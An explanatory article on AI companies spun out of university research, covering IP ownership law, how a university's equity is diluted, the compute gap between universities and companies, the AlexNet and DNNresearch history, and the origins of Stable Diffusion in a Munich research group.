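# AI companies founded from university research groups, and the role of university labs in building frontier models

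## What an academic spin-out is and how research leaves a university

Several organisations that build or test AI models began as research groups inside universities. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image-generation models, grew from the Munich group behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The public ranking of AI models run by Arena, formerly LMArena, began at the University of California, Berkeley. Other university groups train large models or study AI safety without founding a commercial company.

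An academic spin-out is a company that develops research done at a university. The researchers usually start the company themselves, and the university often contributes its rights in the research or holds shares. A university lab is a research group led by a professor at a university. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time.

### What counts as a spin-out

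Official statistics use a narrower definition. HESA's *Spin-out Census C22036* (2024), proposed guidance from the agency that collects data on British universities, defines a spin-out as a firm founded on intellectual property (IP) from a university's research. The IP must be legally protectable, for instance by patent or copyright, but need not be protected yet. A firm that takes over laboratory equipment and skilled staff but no protectable IP is not counted.

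A company founded by students or graduates is a spin-out only if it is based on university research. Google was a spin-out because its search method came from research at Stanford, which owned the patent and licensed it to the company. Facebook was also founded by students, at Harvard, but it used no Harvard research, so it was not a spin-out. HESA keeps student start-ups in a separate category and reclassifies one as a spin-out if it later acquires university IP that is central to its business.

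Hiring professors does not make a company a spin-out either. Facebook recruited Yann LeCun of New York University in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, and he kept his university chair, but this did not change the company's origins. A corporate laboratory on or beside a campus is also not a spin-out, because it belongs to its parent company from the start. Professors and students may work there, and a contract settles who owns the results.

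### From invention disclosure to first investment

The formal route begins when a researcher tells the university about a result with commercial potential, a step called invention disclosure. The disclosure goes to the technology transfer office, the university unit that licenses inventions and manages the university's shares in spin-outs. Usually, according to the *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies* (2023) from Britain's science department (DSIT), the office and the researcher then assess the market for the invention, and the university pays for a patent application if one seems worthwhile.

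The office must also establish who owns the result. It traces the funding behind the research, which can go back decades and involve several institutions. If a charity or another outside body paid for part of the work, the office may need that body's consent. Know-how is harder to check than a patentable invention because people record it less formally.

The office and the researcher then decide whether to license the invention to an existing company or start a new one based on it. The university can keep ownership and grant the company a licence to use the invention, sometimes exclusively, or it can transfer ownership to the company through an assignment.

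The university often takes shares in return. TenU's *University Equity Stakes in Spin-Outs*, a guide from a group of British and American technology transfer offices, distinguishes three reasons for a shareholding: the IP, help with setting up the company, and money the university invests. A 15% stake might therefore be payment for a licence, or it might include shares that a university fund bought on the same terms as other investors.

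Founders also have to decide whether to leave the university. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers leave to run spin-outs more often than senior academics do. Professors more commonly stay and advise the company. A few hold an executive post in both places, which the DSIT review considered impractical once the company grows beyond a certain size. Returning to academia is difficult because years at a company usually mean fewer publications. Of 118 surveyed founders who had left, 12% intended to go back.

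The first outside investors often join the negotiation over the university's terms, because a large university stake leaves fewer shares for them and the founders. In the review's survey, an average of 11 months passed between the agreement to spin out and the final paperwork.

### Who owns an academic invention

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows universities to keep title to inventions from federally funded research. The university must disclose the invention to the funding agency, state in writing within two years of doing so that it will keep title, and apply for a patent in time. The government receives a free, irrevocable licence. It also has "march-in rights", which allow it to license the invention to someone else if, for example, the university does not take effective steps to put it to practical use.

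Stanford University argued that the Act went further and automatically made a university the owner. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011). Mark Holodniy, a research fellow, had signed a form saying that he would "agree to assign" his inventions to Stanford. His supervisor then arranged for him to work at Cetus, a small California company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus made him sign a second form, which said that he would "assign and do hereby assign" to the company whatever he invented through his access to it. While there, he devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood.

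Stanford patented the method. Roche, which had bought the relevant Cetus assets, sold test kits based on it, and Stanford sued. An appeals court read the Stanford form as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus form as an immediate transfer, so Roche was a co-owner and the suit failed. The Supreme Court ruled only on the statute and did not review that reading of the contracts. It held that an invention belongs first to its inventor, and that Bayh-Dole ranks the claims of the university and the government only after the university has obtained the inventor's rights.

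The wording of an employment contract can therefore decide who owns a discovery. AI researchers who hold a university post face the same risk as Holodniy whenever they spend a summer at a company with its own invention agreement. Bayh-Dole covers only inventions that patent or plant-variety law can protect. University policies, employment contracts and grant terms determine who owns the copyright in research software.

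Under the UK Patents Act 1977, an invention that an employee makes in the course of their normal duties generally belongs to the employer, and copyright law has a similar rule for software. Doctoral students write much of the code in AI research, but most students are not employees, so a university normally needs an agreement to acquire their rights.

Germany gave professors personal ownership of their inventions until 2002, an arrangement known as professor's privilege. Since then, universities have been able to claim their staff's inventions, and the inventor receives 30% of the income from a claimed invention. Academic freedom still allows researchers to decline to publish or disclose a result, and professors generally keep the copyright in software they write in independent research. Sweden has kept professor's privilege, but a Swedish university told the DSIT review that many academics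 still go to the technology transfer office for help protecting their IP and building a business.

In China, an invention belongs to the university if a researcher made it as part of the job or mainly with the university's resources. A 2007 law allowed institutions to hold the IP from most state-funded projects. A 2015 reform gave public universities more freedom to license, sell or invest their research results. It also entitled the main contributors to at least half of the net proceeds, or of the shares, that the university receives for the technology. A Chinese university can therefore own shares in a company alongside its own professors, as Tsinghua did in Zhipu.

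### How a university's stake shrinks

A university's percentage stake in a spin-out usually shrinks before the company becomes valuable, through a process called dilution. Each time the company raises money, it typically issues new shares to the investors. The university keeps the same number of shares, but they make up a smaller part of the total.

Suppose a company starts with one million shares and the university takes 10%. The company then holds four funding rounds, and in each one it issues new shares that make up 20% of the new total.

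| Stage | Total shares | University's shares | University's stake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Founding | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| After round 1 | 1,250,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| After round 2 | 1,562,500 | 100,000 | 6.4% |
| After round 3 | 1,953,125 | 100,000 | 5.12% |
| After round 4 | 2,441,406 | 100,000 | 4.1% |

Each round leaves existing shareholders with 80% of their previous percentage, so after four rounds the university's stake is 10% × 0.8⁴, or about 4.1%. The stake can still grow in value. If the company is worth $5 million at founding and $1 billion after the fourth round, the stake rises from $500,000 to about $41 million.

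Some universities take a smaller stake that the company must top up to prevent dilution until it has raised an agreed sum. The DSIT review compared two options at Imperial College London for a life sciences company that raises £5 million and then £15 million. A protected stake of 5% stays at 5%, while an ordinary stake of 20% falls to 5.3%. This makes stakes hard to compare between countries. American universities typically take 3–10%, which looks low beside British figures, but their stakes are often protected from dilution through the first major venture round.

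Even so, British universities' stakes have been falling. Founders in the review's survey recalled that universities first asked for 34% on average, and more than a quarter were first asked for 50% or more. The review recommended 10% or less for typical software spin-outs. TenU's later guide for software companies, summarised in Oxford University Innovation's *Founder-friendly blueprint for boosting UK software spinouts* (2024), suggests 5–10% before any investment, without protection from dilution.

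Universities still took an average stake of 17% in software spin-outs in 2024 and 2025, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026). That average covers only companies in which a university took shares. About a third of the spin-outs in the underlying data had no university shareholding, so the typical software founder may give up less than 17%.

### Why AI companies fit the route badly

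A technology transfer office has most to offer when the university owns something a company cannot do without, such as a drug patent. AI research seldom produces such an asset. Researchers tend to publish their methods in papers and release the code under an open licence, so both the founders and their competitors can use the work without further permission. HESA excludes open licences from its count of licences.

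Much of the remaining value is in what researchers know. Someone who has trained a large model knows how to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips working together and recognise a failing run early. Researchers take that knowledge with them when they leave, and a university generally cannot own a former employee's skill. A group of researchers can resign, start a company and build a better version of their published system from scratch. Under the narrow official definition, their company may not be a spin-out, even though its main asset is experience gained at a university.

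The British data are consistent with this. The Royal Academy of Engineering counts 17% of venture-backed British AI start-ups since 2010 as spin-outs, compared with 43% in life sciences and 56% in quantum technology. Some of the gap is probably due to companies that left a university without a formal transfer of IP. But an AI product is also easier to start outside a laboratory than a quantum computer, and the percentages do not show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

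One argument for universities taking small stakes in software companies is that software needs little capital, and the DSIT review allowed for different terms as AI develops. A company that trains large models has few patents, like other software businesses, but may need more capital than a drug developer. It is likely to go through large funding rounds, which can quickly dilute a small university stake.

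Publication is one of the main ways AI research leaves a university, and developers can release some or all of a model's components. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, documentation, and either its training data or the means to rebuild that data. Open weights are enough to run and adapt a model, but outsiders need the other components to check what went into it or repeat the training.

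The importance of people also explains why professors so often keep positions at both the university and the company, which can create two kinds of conflict. A conflict of interest arises when a private financial stake could bias someone's research, teaching or public advice. A professor who owns shares in an AI company and publishes a test comparing its model with rival models has a conflict of interest, even if the test is fair. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work takes time or loyalty owed to the university. Someone who holds a full-time chair and spends four days a week running a company has this conflict, whether or not they own shares. Universities manage both conflicts through disclosure rules and limits on outside work.

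### Training compute

The largest practical difference between a university lab and a frontier developer is computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the type of neural network behind most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole training run.

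Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would take six months.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these, N is the number of active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but activates 40 billion per token, training on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give an answer ten times too high. The estimate also leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts, as well as failed experiments and the reinforcement learning that often follows the main training run, so a developer's total use of computing power can be much larger.

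### How much investors put into spin-outs

Venture investors put $690 million into first deals with American university spin-outs in 2025, nearly double the previous year's amount, after three years of decline. Semafor's *VCs step in to fund university upstarts* (2026) reports these figures from the data company PitchBook. Later rounds brought in another $6.3 billion. These totals cover every field, and one of the largest recipients was a fusion energy company from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which raised $863 million. Katie Rae, head of the venture firm Engine Ventures, attributed part of the continued growth in early 2026 to cuts in federal research funding.

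Spin-outs remain a small part of American venture capital. Axios (2026), using data from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, put venture investment in all American companies at $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 29% more than in the whole of 2025. That implies a 2025 total of about $320 billion, and the $7 billion for spin-outs was a little over 2% of it.

Investment in British spin-outs fell in 2025. Beauhurst's *Investment into Spinouts 2026* (2026) recorded £1.96 billion of equity investment, down 45% from an unusually strong 2024. AI companies accounted for 71 of the deals. The Royal Academy of Engineering reported a lower total, £1.3 billion, because it counted only venture funding. It also found that venture funding for other British technology start-ups rose by 46% that year, and that AI was one of the main causes.

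## How frontier model development moved from university labs to companies

In 2012, a professor and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built the most accurate image-recognition system of its day and trained it on a home computer. Within months, they had formed a company and auctioned it to Google. By 2025, companies were producing more than 90% of the AI models that a widely used database lists as notable.

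### AlexNet

The Toronto system, AlexNet, assigns photographs to categories such as "leopard" or "container ship". It is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect edges and textures, then combines these over several layers into larger patterns such as a wheel or a face. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on about 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 categories.

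Researchers scored image-recognition systems by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and a single network made more mistakes. On images from the 2010 competition, the AlexNet paper gives a single network's top-5 error as 18.9% in the abstract and 17.0% in the full text.

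Alex Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit neural networks because they carry out many multiplications at once. One training run took five to six days, and Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. Each card could perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second. If both ran at a third of that speed for six days, together they performed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the example 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes more than ten million times as many.

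Universities supplied most of the other ingredients. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, showed that backpropagation, a way to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, could train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun applied it to convolutional networks as a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto. The images came from ImageNet, a dataset that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and her students completed in 2009 by paying online workers to label pictures. Nvidia's main contribution was a consumer GPU that a student could buy. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber had already used GPUs to train a convolutional network that won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets.

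Many computer vision researchers were unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, but they soon changed their minds. According to Hsu, almost no leading papers in the field used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

### The auction of DNNresearch

Technology companies quickly tried to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and their co-author Ilya Sutskever, who responded by incorporating a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. It had no product and no immediate plan to make one. VentureBeat (2024) describes it as a way to handle the companies' interest. Hinton gave a financial reason in a 2025 conversation with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. According to TeamDay's online summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, he said that the money available for an acquisition was about ten times what a buyer would pay in salaries.

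The auction took place in December 2012 in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference. VentureBeat, citing reporting by the journalist Cade Metz, names four bidders: Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind, then a young London start-up. According to Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), the sellers took bids by email and required each bid to be at least $1 million higher than the last. DeepMind had little cash and dropped out early. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and sold to Google, although he could probably have got more.

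The price was almost $15 million for each member of the company. Levine's *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops* described the sale at the time as the purchase of a three-person team with no products or services. Google also obtained the rights to AlexNet. The Computer History Museum had to negotiate with Google for five years before it could publish the original source code in 2025.

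Those rights gave Google little protection from competitors, because the paper explained the method and other programmers wrote their own versions. But competitors could not copy the three researchers' experience of making such networks work, and the acquisition let Google hire all three together.

The university presented the sale as a success for basic research. University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced that Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the company and his university research. Google, which had recently given Hinton's group $600,000, would support his graduate students and respect their academic freedom. The announcement does not mention a university shareholding or payment for a licence.

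Hinton's new position created a possible conflict of commitment, because he now had two employers, and a possible conflict of interest, because one of them also funded his group. But the arrangement kept him for much of the year in Toronto, where his students still had access to him. Sutskever left academic research altogether and later co-founded OpenAI.

Prices rose quickly after this sale. In January 2014 Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, which had one of the world's largest groups of deep-learning researchers. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) reported that some academics were already dismayed by technology companies' pursuit of their field.

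### Notable models by sector

Companies now build almost all of the best-known models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 notable models it counts for 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from other kinds of organisation. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch found no notable models from academia for 2024.

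Most of the shift from university labs to companies happened before ChatGPT was released. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Epoch calls a model notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, was historically important or is highly cited. Its researchers select the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. The criteria may also undercount recent university work, because setting a record now often requires a very large training run and a paper needs time to collect citations. Epoch keeps adding older models, so the totals for past years change.

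The division by sector also hides some university involvement. Stanford HAI's count by organisation, which credits every institution behind a model, lists four notable models for Tsinghua in 2025 and three for the University of Illinois, the same number as Meta. Since only one model that year came from academia alone, most of these must be joint projects. The count doesn't distinguish between a project that combines a company's computers with a professor's idea and a company project with one university co-author.

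The database also gives every model the same weight, so its counts don't measure an organisation's importance at the frontier. Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua each contributed to 26 notable models, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, produced 13. Many of the university models were small systems for a particular task, such as recognising images.

A count of models also leaves out datasets, training methods and tests. It would include AlexNet but not the dataset (ImageNet) or the training method (backpropagation) that AlexNet depended on.

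### Who publishes the research

Universities still publish more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI papers in computer science in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Universities also publish more on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected foundation model papers submitted to eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 and assigned each one to the main institution of its senior author. They counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies.

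| Measure | Academia | Industry | Joint or other | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 1% | 92% | 7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 68% | 11% | 20% | Stanford HAI |
| Foundation-model conference papers, 2022–24 | 74% | 22% | 4% | Hao and colleagues |

Company research is more concentrated than university research. Google and Microsoft published the most foundation-model papers, followed by Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford. Assigning each paper to its senior author's institution hides collaboration between universities and companies, because a paper led by a professor counts as academic even when the other authors work at a company and use its computers.

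Universities also lead in the most influential papers. Stanford HAI found that industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one was a collaboration with authors outside industry. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate.

The fall may have happened because companies are publishing less of their important research, rather than doing less of it. In 2025, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. Several leading companies have also stopped disclosing the size of their models and training data.

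### The computing power available to academics

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time. Allen and Taufer take this figure from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024), a survey of only 50 researchers, 85% of whom had no budget for cloud computing. In a much larger sample, Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers that reported their hardware.

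Training the frontier model in the previous section's example, which took six months on 1,000 modern chips, would take about 125 years on four of them.

These four chips are still enough for useful experiments on small models. In one month, they could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model with one billion parameters on nearly 700 billion tokens. Training Pythia-1B, an open model of that size, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. After testing what was possible on academic hardware, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that better software settings would let a researcher repeat the training on four GPUs in 18 days.

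Conference papers are an imperfect measure of the gap in computing power between universities and companies. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of GPUs that academic and industry papers reported. But companies rarely describe their largest training runs in conference papers, and only about 17% of all the papers gave a number of GPUs. Authors also tend to report fewer GPUs than they used. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the first author's survey answer. In 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly for experiments that the final version left out, and in 15% the author had used fewer.

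A few very large projects raised the mean to 46 GPUs per paper, more than ten times the median. When Hao and colleagues measured computing speed instead of the number of chips, industry dominated the top of the range.

Resources also differ widely between universities. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely grew. The US National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year. Public computing programmes offset some of the difference, but researchers at the most research-intensive American universities use about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national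 systems.

### Professors and graduates who leave for industry

Companies have also recruited many of the people who would otherwise teach and do research at universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI faculty as in 2006.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tracked researchers' affiliations through their publications. They used survival analysis to estimate how likely researchers were to move from a university to a company at each point in time. Researchers who were cited more often or worked on deep learning were more likely to move. Universities therefore lost more influence than the number of departures suggests. Affiliations on papers are a rough guide, though, because someone like Hinton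 can work for a university and a company at the same time.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied how the departure of AI professors from North American universities to industry between 2004 and 2018 affected students' AI start-ups. Students from universities that had lost more professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning.

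This comparison could mislead if professors tended to leave universities or cities that were already in decline. Gofman and Jin ran further tests and concluded that such declines probably did not explain the result. They favor the explanation that students learned less about AI after the professors left. If so, a company that hires a professor also reduces the supply of later spin-outs and student start-ups. The study does not measure the effect on research, and it ends before the boom in large language models.

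More new AI PhDs may now be going into academia. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new PhDs took jobs in academia instead of industry. The statement about jobs probably refers only to the additional graduates. Two years is too short a period to show a lasting reversal, and some graduates may have stayed in academia because companies offered them fewer research jobs.

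### The compute divide

Researchers disagree about how much universities can still contribute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) argues that the gap in computing power between universities and companies is pushing academics out of an important part of the field. It found that academic-only teams had become rarer in topics that need a lot of compute, especially foundation models, and that academics increasingly worked with pre-trained models that companies had released. It predicts that universities will do less to advance the main techniques and less to examine the most influential systems.

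Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, go further, arguing that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should not try. They illustrate the change with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two researchers at Google DeepMind. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the other half went to David Baker, a professor at the University of Washington. The physics prize that year went to Hinton and John Hopfield for work they did largely at universities.

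Academics lead about three-quarters of the papers on foundation models, and such papers grew from 2% of accepted papers at the eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. These figures do not support the stronger claim that academic contributions are ending. However, Hao and colleagues classified only 13.3% of the papers as studies of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Another 36.1% adapted or analysed models after that stage, and 48.7% studied trained models in use. Pre-training was also the only stage at which papers used significantly more GPUs. These percentages cover companies as well as universities, but they are consistent with Besiroglu and colleagues' account of academics working on models that companies have already built.

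Methods from universities still reach frontier models. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, working at the University of Montreal, introduced an attention mechanism that lets a translation system focus on the relevant words in a sentence. Google researchers made attention the basis of the transformer in 2017, and most current language models use that design. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on human judgements of its answers, and Meta used it in its Llama 3 models the following year. Researchers could demonstrate the value of both attention and direct preference optimisation in experiments far smaller than a frontier training run.

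Algorithmic progress is the best reason to expect universities to remain important, because a group with few computers has more to offer if better ideas matter more than larger computers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

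But Kaplan did not say that the better algorithms came from universities, and he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to test many ideas, since a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. The limit of 10²⁶ operations is low by industry standards, but four of the chips in the earlier example would take almost 2,000 years to reach it.

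Better algorithms alone do not close the gap between universities and companies. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten. A model that required 1,000 chips now requires 100, still far more than most academics have. A company with 1,000 chips can use the same method to train a better model. Universities can therefore reach older levels of capability with less compute, but the frontier keeps moving. Academics also benefit only from the methods that companies publish. Google published the transformer design, and Dean told Hinton in 2025 that the company did not regret it (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*), but companies now share fewer details of their leading models.

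Larger models do not always perform better. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI attributes OLMo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. However, the Allen Institute is not a university, and most academic groups still cannot train a model with 32 billion parameters.

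Academics outside computer science also work behind the frontier. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers that cited foundation models and identified which ones used the models. By 2024 the average newly built model was 6.9 times larger than the average model that scientists adopted. In 2015, by contrast, scientists used models 5.4 times larger than the average new one. Cost may explain part of the change, but many scientists analyse images, for which a small and well-tested model may be enough. Papers that used larger models received more citations, although well-funded groups might have received more anyway.

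Outside researchers need access to models as well as compute to scrutinize them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers offered 45 through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send questions to a model and read its answers but not inspect its weights. Even a university with thousands of GPUs could not examine such a model's weights or training data without the company's permission. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend both publicly funded computing and arrangements that give outside researchers controlled access to companies' systems.

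Academics can do a lot of research through an API. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley and other universities created MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago created SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Companies then used both tests to advertise their models. Building a good test depends mainly on expertise and careful checking, which a small group can provide.

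Chesterman and Loy want universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking where results come from, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. That role requires independence as well as technical skill, but companies employ some of the professors who would do the judging, fund their groups, and decide how much of a model outsiders may see.

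## Munich: Stable Diffusion, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is an image generator that anyone can download and run on a home computer. Its method came from Björn Ommer's research group, CompVis, which moved from Heidelberg University to Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power for the public version. Most of the researchers who developed the method later founded Black Forest Labs, which investors valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025.

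### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To train the model, developers add different amounts of noise to millions of pictures and have a neural network predict the noise they added.

Leading diffusion models in 2021 worked directly on pixels. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers, and the network had to process all of them at every step. Many of those numbers record detail that people barely notice. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process to a compressed version of the image, called its latent representation. Their method has four parts:

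1. An encoder compresses the image. In one version it turns the 256 × 256 × 3 image into a 32 × 32 × 4 grid. The grid has 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image.
2. The software adds noise to the grid, and a second network learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it.
3. A text encoder converts the user's description into lists of numbers. Through cross-attention, a form of the attention mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation, each region of the grid can draw on the relevant words while the network removes noise.
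4. A decoder turns the clean grid back into a full-size image in a single pass.

The encoder is needed only for training and for editing existing pictures. To generate an image from text alone, the software fills the grid with random numbers and starts at the third part. Training minimises this quantity:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy grid at step t, τ(y) is the encoded text, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The formula gives the average squared difference between the added noise and the prediction.

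Developers train the encoder and decoder first and can reuse them for many diffusion models. The main design choice is how strongly to compress. Rombach and colleagues tried shrinking each side of the image by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, training each model on one Nvidia A100 chip. Factors between 4 and 16 worked best. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and at 32 the encoder discarded so much detail that quality soon stopped improving.

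### Why a university group could afford it

On the same chip, the uncompressed model could process seven images at a time, while the model with a compression factor of 8 could process 64. The paper also compared its models with ADM, OpenAI's leading pixel-based model, on images from the ImageNet collection. It measured computing in V100-days, the number of days the work would take on one Nvidia V100, an older chip. It measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

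| Model | Training compute (V100-days) | FID | Images generated per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADM, working on pixels | 962 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
| Latent diffusion, factor 8 | 91 | 8.11 | 1.93 |
| Latent diffusion, factor 4 | 271 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

The best latent model beat ADM with less than a third of the training compute. Rombach and colleagues assumed that an A100 does the work of 2.2 V100s. At that rate, training their model would take about 123 days on one A100, or a month on the four chips that a typical academic can use, while ADM would need more than a year on one A100. Training the encoder and decoder added 29 V100-days, but the group had to do that only once.

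On pictures of bedrooms, ADM had a better FID than the model that used compression (1.9 against 2.95), though it used about four times as much compute. The compressed grid also limits precision in tasks that depend on exact pixels.

To generate images from text, the group trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on 400 million captioned images. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 12.63. That was close to the 12.24 of OpenAI's GLIDE, which the paper lists at 6 billion parameters. The research received public funding from Germany's national research foundation and an economics ministry project on safe automated driving. The group published its code and trained models, so anyone could build on them.

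### Who supplied what to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was a latent diffusion model with about one billion parameters, fewer than the group's earlier text-to-image model, but its developers trained it on more data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named two leaders of the work: Robin Rombach, a doctoral researcher at LMU, and Patrick Esser, a co-author of the 2021 paper who worked at Runway, a video-editing software company.

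Stability AI, which Emad Mostaque and Cyrus Hodes had founded in 2019, contributed the computers. It had a cluster of 4,000 A100 chips. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, written by Rombach and Esser, training used 256 A100s for a total of 150,000 chip-hours. The same training would have taken more than four years on four A100s. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, it would have cost $600,000.

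The training images came through LAION, a German non-profit. Its LAION-5B dataset contains more than five billion links to images on the web, each with its accompanying text, but not the images themselves. The developers first trained the model on the part of the dataset with English captions, then on a smaller selection of images that software had rated as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark. The software that rated attractiveness was trained on ratings from early Stable Diffusion testers.

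Stable Diffusion also reused CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text and then released. The developers used CLIP as the text encoder without changing it. The finished system could run on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. A university method had made the model affordable to run, but the public version still depended on a company's chips, a non-profit's data and OpenAI's text encoder.

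### The dispute over credit

Ommer and Mostaque later disagreed publicly about Stability's role. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) summarises a Forbes investigation in which Ommer said of Stability, "They jumped on this wagon only later on." He said that, as far as he knew, the company had not been aware of the research when his group did it, and he accused Stability of using a large press department to rewrite history. Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator alongside the LMU group and Runway.

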